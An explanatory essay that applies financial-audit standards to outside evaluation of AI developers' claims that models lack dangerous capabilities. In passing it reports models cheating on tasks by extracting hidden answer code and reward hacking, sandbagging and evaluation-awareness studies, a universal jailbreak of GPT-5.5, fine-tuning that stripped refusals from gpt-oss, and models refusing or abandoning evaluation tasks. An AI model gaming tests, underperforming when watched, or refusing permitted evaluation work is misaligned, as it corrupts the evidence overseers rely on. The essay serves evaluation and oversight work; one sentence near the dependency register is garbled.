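# Auditing AI safety claims that depend on the developer's own elicitation and models

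## What evaluators take from the developer, and how auditors handle the same problem

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In many of the resulting safety claims, called inability claims, the developer argues that a model is safe in some respect because it cannot do a dangerous task well enough. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what score would count as dangerous. Outside evaluators such as nonprofits, security firms and government institutes check some of these claims, often with material from the developer. Financial auditors face a similar problem because company accounts contain many figures that nobody can observe and that the company's own management estimates.

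METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, endorsed OpenAI's claim in June 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol cannot fully automate AI research and development, and so stays below the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. But METR had trouble confirming this with its own measurements. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working hours, at which the model succeeds half the time, but Sol cheated too often for the estimate to mean much. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were excluded. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied instead on benchmark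 scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

OpenAI then summarized METR's judgment under external evaluations in the model's system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI mentioned in the summary that METR had considered results shared by OpenAI, but a hurried reader could still easily treat METR's judgment and OpenAI's results as separate evidence when they are mostly the same evidence.

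Anthropic's external evaluator, METR, also relied on information from the developer, but readers got less warning of this. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that external testing by METR had produced findings consistent with its own assessment of automated AI research. But METR (2026) described its assessment as resting primarily on information from Anthropic and on background trends. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran a few tests of its own to complement those sources.

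### What the developer supplies

An evaluator first needs access to the model, and the developer decides which version, for how long and with which protections switched on. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the final version, a "railfree" version (the name suggests a model without its guardrails) and one that exposed its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The version matters because when a model refuses a dangerous request, the evaluator learns little about whether it could have fulfilled it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what the company gives evaluators, including models with fewer safety measures, early versions and selected test results. Developers often supply the computing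 budget too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges both access and tokens (the units of text that models process and developers bill for) from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

Evaluators can also take the developer's harness, or scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it work on a task: prompts, tools, memory, retries and the logic that connects them. OpenAI sent METR a guide to setting up Codex, its own coding harness, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks everyone who tests the capabilities of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex. This is sensible because a stripped-down interface can make a capable model look weak, but it also means that the evaluator starts from the developer's idea of how to get the best out of the model.

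Evaluators also take reasoning traces, reports of internal incidents, and questionnaire answers from the developer, all of which concern what the developer has already seen. An evaluator could not produce most of this material alone, least of all the incident reports.

Finally, the developer hands over its conclusions, including capability estimates and thresholds. In one of OpenAI's tests for Critical biological capability, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package their genetic cargo. GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.529 with the laboratory results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. A simple baseline scores 0.288. On the advice of internal and external experts, OpenAI "preliminarily" set its indicative threshold at 0.600, so it treated Sol as below the threshold. An evaluator could rerun that test and reproduce the 0.529 without learning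 whether 0.600 is the right threshold or whether a better harness would have raised the model's score above it.

### Why failures do not show inability

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra training, more attempts or a larger computing budget. OpenAI cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, and OpenAI advises reporting such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

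A single success proves that a model can do a task, because the claim requires only that at least one setup works. The claim that a model cannot do the task covers every setup that a relevant user might try, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and a failed test rules out only one of them.

Successes need checking as well. When METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, it first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, or getting credit through a shortcut. Reviewers can tell whether a success was genuine by inspecting it, but they can't tell from a failure what the model would have done with a harness it wasn't given.

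OpenAI's cybersecurity claim for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a safety claim can depend on the developer's own elicitation. The company had the model look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, using a research harness that ran many lines of investigation in parallel, some of them for days. Sol found credible memory-safety leads and in some cases gained a controlled foothold that an attacker could build on, but it did not produce a complete working exploit. OpenAI treats this as evidence against Critical cyber capability, and it is, because the attempt was long and well resourced. But OpenAI says the model failed "in standard configurations", and concedes in the same card that scaffolding could elicit behavior beyond what it or its outside testers observed. OpenAI says the main bottleneck was judging which leads deserved deep investment. A skilled human working with the model, or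 a harness with better triage, might supply some of that judgment.

### How auditors judge a figure nobody can observe

A bank does not know how much of the money it has lent will be repaid, so it records a loan-loss allowance, which lowers the reported value of its loans to cover the defaults it expects. In the simplest version, the bank multiplies the sum lent by the share it expects to default and by the fraction of a defaulted loan it expects to lose. With invented figures of $1 billion, 2% and 40%, the allowance is $8 million. A default rate of 3% would raise the allowance to $12 million and cut profit by the extra $4 million, yet both rates may be defensible. Auditors face the same problem with the fair value of an asset that seldom trades, because management estimates what a buyer would pay and the auditor must judge that estimate without a market price to compare it with.

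In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, covers such figures in *AS 2501*. The international counterpart is ISA 540 (Revised), whose text the AASC, the Philippine standard-setter, reprints in *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*. Several auditing terms also apply to AI.

ISA 540 defines *estimation uncertainty* as "susceptibility to an inherent lack of precision in measurement". This uncertainty would remain even if everyone were honest and careful. *Management bias* is a lack of neutrality by management in preparing information, whether intended or not. The standard's example is a wish to reach a profit target. Estimation uncertainty makes bias easier because management can pick a convenient answer from a wide range of defensible ones. Similarly, a developer that wants to release a model on schedule has a reason to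 prefer a low capability estimate, and can pick one from the range of defensible estimates.

*Professional skepticism* is the auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically. Under ISA 540, auditors may not design their procedures to favor evidence that corroborates management's figure or to exclude evidence that contradicts it.

An error is *material* if it could plausibly change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The $4 million above would be material for a bank that earns $40 million a year but trivial for one that earns $4 billion. The natural equivalent for a capability estimate is an error large enough to put the model on the wrong side of a threshold, because that would change the decision about safeguards. By this test, a modest understatement of Sol's score of 0.529 would be material, but the same understatement of a score of 0.1 would not.

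Auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance. A full audit aims for *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence that supports a positive opinion on the accounts. A lighter review, mostly inquiries and analysis of the figures, gives *limited assurance*, and the accountant reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. METR disclaims formal assurance of either kind. It warned that the public should not rely on its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust oversight. METR (2026) said its work on Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

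Auditors use "model" to mean the computational tool that turns data and assumptions into an estimate, such as the bank's formula for defaults, whereas in AI evaluation the model is usually what is being measured. The bank's valuation model therefore corresponds to the developer's tasks, harness and scoring rules, and the AI model corresponds to the loans. The correspondence is imperfect because developers also use AI models to grade tests, which makes those models part of the measuring tool.

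### The three approaches

AS 2501 and ISA 540 allow an auditor to test an estimate in three ways, alone or in combination.

The auditor can test the company's process by examining the method, the data and the significant assumptions, which in the bank's case would include the 2% default rate. The PCAOB counts an assumption as significant if, for example, a minor change in it moves the estimate a lot, or if it is open to manipulation. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results, much as an auditor tests a company's process. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to their recommendations.

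The auditor can also make an independent estimate and compare it with the company's, as METR attempted with its time-horizon measurement. The auditor may borrow the company's data, assumptions or methods, which makes the estimate less independent, but the PCAOB requires the auditor to test whatever it borrows. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol describes no such test of the benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. If the auditor's estimate is a range, it may include only reasonable outcomes that sufficient evidence supports, so an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours would be very unlikely to qualify.

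The remaining approach is to look at later events. If borrowers default in February, that may be evidence about the state of the loans on December 31. The event has to reflect conditions at the measurement date, and the longer the gap, the more likely those conditions have changed. This approach works fairly well for AI evaluations too. If someone builds a better harness two months after a release and the same model then completes a task it had failed, the model had that potential all along and the first estimate was too low. If the developer has retrained the model in the meantime, the new success is much weaker evidence about the old version.

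The standards also cover cases where a company has not adequately addressed the uncertainty in its own estimates. In the flowchart of *ISA 540 (Revised)*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the auditor first asks management to address it further. If the response is still inadequate, the auditor develops a separate estimate as far as practicable.

### Where the comparison fails

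Accounting has rules for what an estimate should measure. An auditor who calls an allowance reasonable means that it is reasonable under a particular financial reporting framework, which the company did not write, whereas AI developers write their own. For the most serious biological risks, OpenAI asks whether a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Anthropic asks whether a model could functionally replace rare expert talent. These criteria may or may not be equivalent, and no accepted method exists for turning either into a score. METR's three time horizons for one model show the difficulty at a smaller scale, whereas an accountant with three such answers could look up which treatment the framework requires.

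Evaluators also have few legal powers to demand evidence, whereas the law requires many companies to undergo an audit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) notes that evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper proposes three levels to define it, from "black-box" access with minimal information to "white-box" access, which includes the model's internals, with comprehensive information. Developers can also agree to give evaluators more access. When METR (2026) published its view that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, it referred readers to a separate assessment of Anthropic that drew on much more internal information.

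The direction of error also matters more in AI. Auditors object to an allowance that is either too large or too small, because both mislead investors. With dangerous capabilities, the error to fear is understatement, so evaluators need an upper bound more than a best guess, and upper bounds are hard to get. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to get an upper bound quickly. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks. Developers can at least choose scoring methods that err toward overstatement. On a set of biology questions that models sometimes refuse to answer, OpenAI also reports the score with every refusal counted as a success. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this raised the result from 65% to 83.8%, above OpenAI's 80% threshold.

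Unlike a loan, an AI model might also behave differently because an auditor is looking at it. The worry for an inability claim is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, so there was little sign of sandbagging in that experiment, though in 52% of the samples the model's reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test.

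Results for newer models are less reassuring. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behavior and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These audits covered conduct rather than capability, so they do not show that the models hid what they could do. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the models' behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot correct for the effect.

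## State the claim and list what it rests on

Before testing anything, an evaluator has to know exactly what the developer is claiming. Suppose a developer announces that its new model "does not meaningfully help novices attack critical infrastructure." If an evaluator then got the model to find a flaw in a water plant's software, the developer could reply that the evaluator was no novice, that the flaw was minor, or that the help was not meaningful.

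*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove most of the room for interpretation in a safety claim. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The template starts from the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into narrower claims until a test result can support or refute each one. To do this, the developer has to name an attacker, a method of harm and a target, and then the tasks, the passing score and the test conditions.

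To treat the invented announcement in the same way, the developer would have to settle seven things:

- Model version: the checkpoint (a saved state of the model) that the developer will release.
- Task: finding exploitable flaws in industrial software, for which 100 test tasks stand in.
- Actor: someone with a technical background but no security training.
- Resources: a harness that anyone can download, 20 million tokens per task and five attempts.
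- Safeguards: off, because an inability claim has to hold without them.
- Threshold: 50 tasks solved, the average for security apprentices working without AI.
- Period: six months from release, or until the developer retrains the model.

The claim is now that the model solves fewer than 50 of the 100 tasks under these conditions. The developer reports a score of 38.

OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations has a similar list of what a report should state, including the tools, the number of attempts and the cost. The list omits the threshold and the period, and an inability claim needs both. The period matters most for open-weight models, where six months would be far too short because anyone can download the model and the developer cannot recall it.

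OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success, because a low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $40, an attacker would pay about $800 per success on average, which might deter a casual attacker but not a criminal group.

To make the claim specific, the developer has replaced attacks on water plants, which the public cares about, with 100 test tasks. Goemans and colleagues call this substitution, and it works only if the tasks are representative of real attacks. Each substitution adds an assumption that the evaluator should write down.

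### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI divides the claims that evaluations test into three kinds, and each needs a different harness.

OpenAI recommends testing a claim about capability under strong elicitation, such as the invented example, with the strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use. Evaluators comparing models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. Evaluators testing a claim about safeguards should build the strongest credible attack that the relevant adversary could mount.

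A shared harness is fair for comparing models because differences in scores probably come from the models. But it can leave out a feature that one model needs. GPT-5.5, for instance, does better on OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the harness uses compaction, which preserves relevant context during long tasks. A harness without compaction could still rank several models sensibly, but its results would be weak evidence that GPT-5.5 cannot carry out a long attack. When evaluators instead tune a harness for each model, it is a mistake to attribute the whole difference in scores to the models. OpenAI asks evaluators to label such results as comparisons between systems.

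METR's time horizon is mainly for comparing models. METR applies the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses to each batch of models, and when it expanded the tasks and changed its testing software, it retested models under the new setup. This consistency makes the trend easier to trust, but it doesn't show that any one model got the harness that suited it best.

Safeguard tests need a harness that helps the attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. The institute's experts used Codex to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from turn to turn. Testers who only typed forbidden requests could have missed how far a prepared attacker would get. But OpenAI warns that a tester with far more resources than the real adversary can overstate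 the danger.

OpenAI suggests its own Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. Codex is open source, so others can inspect it, but a harness made by one competitor may still suit that competitor's models best. An evaluator who uses it to compare companies should check whether another harness produces the same ranking.

### Method, data and assumptions

Once the claim is settled, the evaluator can ask what the reported 38 depends on. ISA 540, which the AASC reprints, divides an estimate into method, data and assumptions. The method is the measurement technique. Data are facts that someone can observe directly or get from an outside party. Assumptions are judgments, often chosen from several reasonable alternatives.

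In the example, the method is to run the model on each task up to five times, count a task as solved if any attempt works, and compare the total with the apprentices' average. The data include the transcripts of those attempts and the apprentices' scores. The developer assumes that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the apprentices it recruited are typical.

Some inputs that look like data are closer to assumptions. ISA 540 counts the output of an analytical technique as data only if the technique has a well-established theoretical basis and so requires less judgment. If an AI model grades the answers, its grades would probably not count as data until someone had checked them against human grades.

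Under the standard, auditors also consider how far uncertainty, complexity and subjectivity affect an estimate. Expected loan losses tend to be high on all three, but the three don't always occur together. An allowance for unsold stock may need complicated systems but little judgment, while the likely cost of a lawsuit may depend on a single judgment that is simple to state but very uncertain.

The harness is like the loan losses because it has many parts, its designers made many choices, and nobody knows how much better another harness would do. An AI grader is more like the unsold stock, at least when each task has a known answer. The threshold is like the lawsuit. Prompts are simple but subjective. The choice of tasks is uncertain, subjective and moderately complex. The human baseline is easy to calculate, but it is uncertain when few people took part, and choosing whom to recruit takes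 some judgment. The checkpoint should be low in complexity, subjectivity and uncertainty, because which version the developer tested is a matter of fact.

The evaluator can use these ratings to choose the type of check. Rerunning a complicated calculation can expose a mistake in it, but checking a subjective choice, such as the threshold, requires other people's judgments and the developer's reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

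To find the significant assumptions, the evaluator has to know how much each one can change the result. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to measure this. It reanalyzes a study in which language models identified medical conditions correctly 95% of the time from complete cases written by doctors. The figure was 34% when members of the public used the models for help. Replacing the doctors' questions with patients' own lowered the score from 95% to 83%, and allowing a conversation over several turns lowered it further to 64%. The remaining 30-point drop came from assumptions that no collection of test conversations can settle, such as whether people act on the model's advice.

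The individual shares depend on the order in which one changes the assumptions, so Raman and colleagues treat them as a rough ranking. In their example, the test made the models look more useful than they were. With an inability claim, the main worry is that the test makes a model look too weak. An evaluator can still use the same procedure by changing one input at a time and recording how much the score changes.

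### Distance from the threshold

An error is material if correcting it would bring the score up to the threshold. The invented model solved 38 tasks and the threshold is 50, so only an error of at least 12 tasks is material. Had the model solved 49, a single wrongly marked answer would have been material.

However, the margin is calculated from the score that is in doubt. ISA 540 warns auditors not to judge how prone an estimate is to error by its size alone, because the estimate may be understated. A low score may be understated in the same way. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a case where a new harness raised the share of one class of software flaws that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit from 5% to 71%. An evaluator should therefore try at least one serious change to the harness before treating a wide margin as a reason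 to do less work.

The evaluator's uncertainty may also exceed the margin. If the evidence supports any figure from 30 to 70 tasks, the range is more than three times as wide as the margin and includes the threshold. ISA 540 says such a wide range can be appropriate but may be a reason to reconsider whether the evidence is sufficient.

### A worked dependency register

A dependency register is a table of everything the result depends on. The register below is for the invented claim, and its figures are also invented.

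| Input | Who supplied it | How an error would move the result | How to check it | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Developer | A weak harness lowers the score. One with better memory solved 7 more tasks. | Rerun the tasks in other harnesses | Harnesses nobody has tried |
| Prompts | Developer | Poor prompts lower the score. | Have outsiders rewrite the prompts for a sample of tasks | Prompts that an attacker might find after months of trying |
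| Model checkpoint | Developer | An earlier version would probably score lower. | Compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released files | Whether switching off the safeguards also changed the model's skill |
| Task set | Contractor chosen by the developer | Broken or unusually hard tasks lower the score. Leaked answers raise it. | Have experts review the tasks and add new, private ones | Whether the tasks predict success in a real attack |
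| Grader | Developer's AI model | Rejecting correct answers lowers the score. Accepting shortcuts raises it. Human markers found 3 solved tasks among the 62 failures. | Mark successes and failures by hand | Mistakes that the human markers also make |
| Human baseline | Developer's study of 12 apprentices | Unusually able apprentices raise the threshold and make the model look safer. The 95% interval for their average is 44 to 56. | Test more people and check their experience, pay and time limits | Whether people in a study try as hard as real attackers |
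| Threshold | Developer's safety policy | A threshold that is too high lets a dangerous model pass. | Ask outside experts where serious harm would begin | The score at which it really begins |

No single row overturns the claim, but the three together could. The better harness raises the score to 45 and the corrected marking raises it to 41, both below 50. If typical apprentices would solve only 44 tasks, the original 38 is still below their level. If all three problems are real, however, the model solves between 45 and 48 tasks, depending on how many of the three wrongly marked tasks are also among the seven extra successes. That is above the 44 that typical apprentices might solve, so the developer can no longer say with confidence that the model is below apprentice level.

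The column on who supplied each input matters for a similar reason. Here the developer supplied six of the seven inputs and chose who supplied the seventh, so if it wanted a low score, that could have affected all of them.

Real safety arguments have the same weaknesses. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on arguments of this kind, gives the example of *Assurance 2.0* (2020)

Published safety arguments have similar weaknesses. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters, or reasons a claim may fail despite its evidence, for a safety case that relies partly on inability. One open defeater is that the human baselines are so noisy that the comparison reverses on two of five tasks. Another is that two claims rest on the same evaluation method, so a fault in it would weaken both.

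### Whether the list can be complete

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to identify and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations as part of their case for safety. These include the assumptions that the developer has considered all the important threats, that the test tasks are valid stand-ins for dangerous ones, and that the testers adequately elicited the model's abilities. Outside evaluators also make assumptions, for instance when they use a developer's benchmark scores, and could reasonably accept the same duty.

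The main objection is that nobody can list everything a claim rests on. Barnett and Thiergart do not present their list as exhaustive, and they argue in their follow-up paper that evaluators will overlook threats they haven't imagined. For example, a language model that had also learned from genomic data might spot biological threats that humans miss. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

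The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which covers every possible attack by definition. But a developer cannot test in advance for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the list is complete only because "novel" includes attacks that are still unknown. The template also attributes under-elicitation to either insufficient effort or sandbagging, and assumes without evidence that these are the only key sources.

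Developers can partly make up for an incomplete list. Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring for new kinds of attack after release, with a plan for revising the safety case and taking the model offline. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also recommends monitoring when developers are unsure of the conditions in which people will use a system. This works much better for a model on the developer's own servers than for one that thousands of people have downloaded. Goemans and colleagues also suggest conservative thresholds. In the invented example, the developer could act at 35 tasks instead of 50 to leave room for unlisted errors, although nobody can calculate how much room is enough.

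The objection is right that a register that looks complete cannot prove a model safe. But that is a weak reason not to keep one, since three ordinary rows were enough to cast doubt on the invented claim. The effort of testing assumptions is a lesser problem. Raman and colleagues answer that many assumptions need only a few samples to test, and that the results show where more intensive work is necessary.

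A long list of doubts can also make an argument look more thoroughly examined than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls superficial doubts that have this effect "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It recommends recording the reasoning and potential impact of each doubt, and explaining why reviewers dismissed any of them. A list of forty trivial doubts that omits the harness is not a useful declaration of the developer's assumptions.

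### What an outside check can conclude

The register lists what needs checking, but an evaluator rarely has the time or access to check every row. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions that outside assessments can serve. The Forum is an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, so its account reflects the developers' perspective.

Confirmation means examining the developer's own assessment. An evaluator may rerun the tests, review their design or check the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion. Rerunning the 100 tasks with the developer's harness and getting a score near 38 would show only that the result was reproducible. Reviewing the design might expose the weak harness, but the Forum notes that a design review cannot catch errors that appear only when the tests run. Checking the reasoning depends on documents,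 which may describe what the developer planned rather than what it did.

In robustness work, the evaluator chooses the methods, including deliberate attacks on safeguards. An evaluator that built its own harness and still got fewer than 50 tasks could report that a separate attempt to refute the claim had failed. The strength of that evidence depends on the evaluator's skill and time, and the Forum says that few people have both elicitation skills and deep knowledge of the relevant field.

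Supplementation means adding outside expertise to the developer's own work, as when the contractor wrote the 100 tasks. It may improve the evaluation a good deal, but it is part of the evidence for the claim and should not count as an outside check on it.

An engagement can change function partway through. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol began as robustness work, with METR measuring the time horizon itself, and moved closer to confirmation when METR fell back on OpenAI's benchmark scores.

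The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a threshold, while a model close to one might also need robustness work. The hypothetical model looked fairly safe with a score of 38 against a threshold of 50. If it scores 45 to 48 and the apprentice average may be as low as 44, rerunning the developer's tests would not settle the question, and the evaluator would need to test the elicitation itself.

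## Test the developer's own elicitation

An evaluator can start by checking the developer's work for places where it went wrong or stopped too early. This is the first of the three audit approaches in AS 2501, testing the company's process. It usually takes much less work than making a separate estimate because the developer has already run the experiments.

This testing is easy to do badly. *Audit Focus* (2025), by staff at the audit regulator PCAOB, lists common failings at firms that audit smaller companies. Some auditors never identified the significant assumptions behind an estimate. Others only asked management about the assumptions or redid management's arithmetic. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by only interviewing the developer's staff and recalculating the pass rate from a spreadsheet. The arithmetic behind a score of 38 out of 100 can be correct even if the model's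 tools were broken in half the runs.

### From accounting estimates to elicitation

The PCAOB requires auditors to check that a company's method complies with the financial reporting framework and suits the item it measures. AI has no settled framework of this kind. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". An evaluator can still ask whether the developer's elicitation method suits the safety claim it supports.

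Auditors must also find out why a company changed its method, and why it chose one method when others would have given significantly different figures. The same questions apply to AI developers, who often try several harnesses before they report a score, so the evaluator should ask for the scores from all of them. For an inability claim, the highest valid score matters most, even if it came from a harness that the developer later dropped. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* tells researchers to report both negative and positive results, and a developer that does the same can easily show what it tried.

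Data from the company must be accurate, complete and detailed enough for the audit, and consistent with the company's other uses of it. For an AI evaluator, complete data means every transcript, or a sample chosen by the evaluator rather than the developer. Public documents vary in the details they provide. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each included useful details the others left out.

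Auditors must judge whether the significant assumptions are reasonable individually and in combination. One of the most important assumptions in elicitation is who the attacker is. The UK AI Security Institute notes that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. A developer that assumes an amateur attacker will stop eliciting much sooner than one that assumes a state laboratory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 75% on this point. The framework tied the elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but it didn't specify those resources or how much computing power would go into fine-tuning.

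For the most critical estimates, auditors must also understand how management tested the effect of changing its assumptions. The closest equivalent in AI is a plot of the model's score against its token budget. Suppose the hypothetical model from the previous section solves 26 tasks with 5 million tokens per task, 32 with 10 million and 38 with 20 million. It solves six more tasks each time the budget doubles, so if the trend continued, it would reach the threshold of 50 at 80 million tokens per task. The developer would need a good reason to think that attackers could not use that many.

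### A checklist for the elicitation process

The checklist below combines these requirements with guidance for outside evaluators from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

| Check | What to ask for | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
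| Fine-tuning data | Each dataset, its size and the skill it should teach | Little or no data for the skill in which the model is weakest |
| Tools and harness | The code, and scores from rejected versions | Failures caused by timeouts or misread tool output |
| Attempts and tokens | Limits per attempt, number of attempts, reasoning setting | The relevant attacker could afford far more |
| Score against budget | Scores at several budgets | The score is still rising at the largest one |
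| Tuning and test tasks | How the developer divided them | The developer tuned the prompts on the tasks it reports |
| Refusals | Refusal rates with and without safeguards | Refusals count as failures |
| Transcripts | All of them, or a sample the evaluator draws | The developer chose the sample |
| Task errors | Reference solutions for tasks the model never solved | Missing files, broken tools or wrong answers in the key |
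| Checkpoint | Records identifying the tested and released versions | Training continued after the tests |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers tuning on the same tasks used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. When a developer claims that a model can't do something, too little tuning is more dangerous than this mistake, which usually raises the score and so tends to err on the safe side.

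A model can also do worse than it should because of how a provider runs it. Providers sometimes compress a model to save memory, or reduce how much text it can take in, and average scores may not reveal either change. The Network recommends comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating any large gap.

### Find out why the model failed

A model that refuses a task, or whose tools don't work, will fail even if it could do the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows how much this can distort a score. The institute gave nine models 71 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and analyzed all 6,390 transcripts. One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It mostly refused through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted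 these refusals as failures, but the institute concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve the tasks it had not attempted.

Other models made an initial attempt and then stopped, for instance declaring the task impossible or telling the user what to do next. The institute also found that two models used little reasoning even though it had set their reasoning effort to "high", a problem that an evaluator who checked only the settings would have missed.

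Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, explain how to look for such problems. They advise dealing first with faults in the test environment, since these can distort everything else. Searching for phrases such as "command not found" will catch many missing tools. Refusals are harder to find. When the team investigated unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking tasks, a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others. They then had an AI model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal.

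An evaluator who uses such a classifier should check a sample of its decisions by hand, including transcripts in which it found nothing, because otherwise nobody will notice what it misses. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading transcripts that hit token limits and those in which a model failed an easy task after solving much harder ones.

In the invented example, the model failed 62 of the 100 tasks. If it refused every attempt at ten of those 62, the test didn't measure whether the model can do those ten, and its true score could be anywhere from 38 to 48. The developer should remove the refusals and run the ten tasks again.

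### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 gave outsiders a chance to review an elicitation process before the developer had finished it. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so testing only the released version would give little evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI acted as an attacker to test how close fine-tuning could bring the model to "High" capability, the level below Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The imagined attacker has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

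The team trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that meet a goal. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly 0% without much loss of general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team used o3 to insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. This does well on the checklist because the developer found the weakest skill and collected data for it.

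For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. It blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating through the browser.

Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is rarely written down, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability level. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

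After the cybersecurity training, scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and the model completed none of five simulated network attacks unaided. The paper suggests that the model had some successes with hints, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports none even with hints. The team tested a near-final checkpoint, which may explain the difference, and warns that its numbers are not exactly comparable with the card's.

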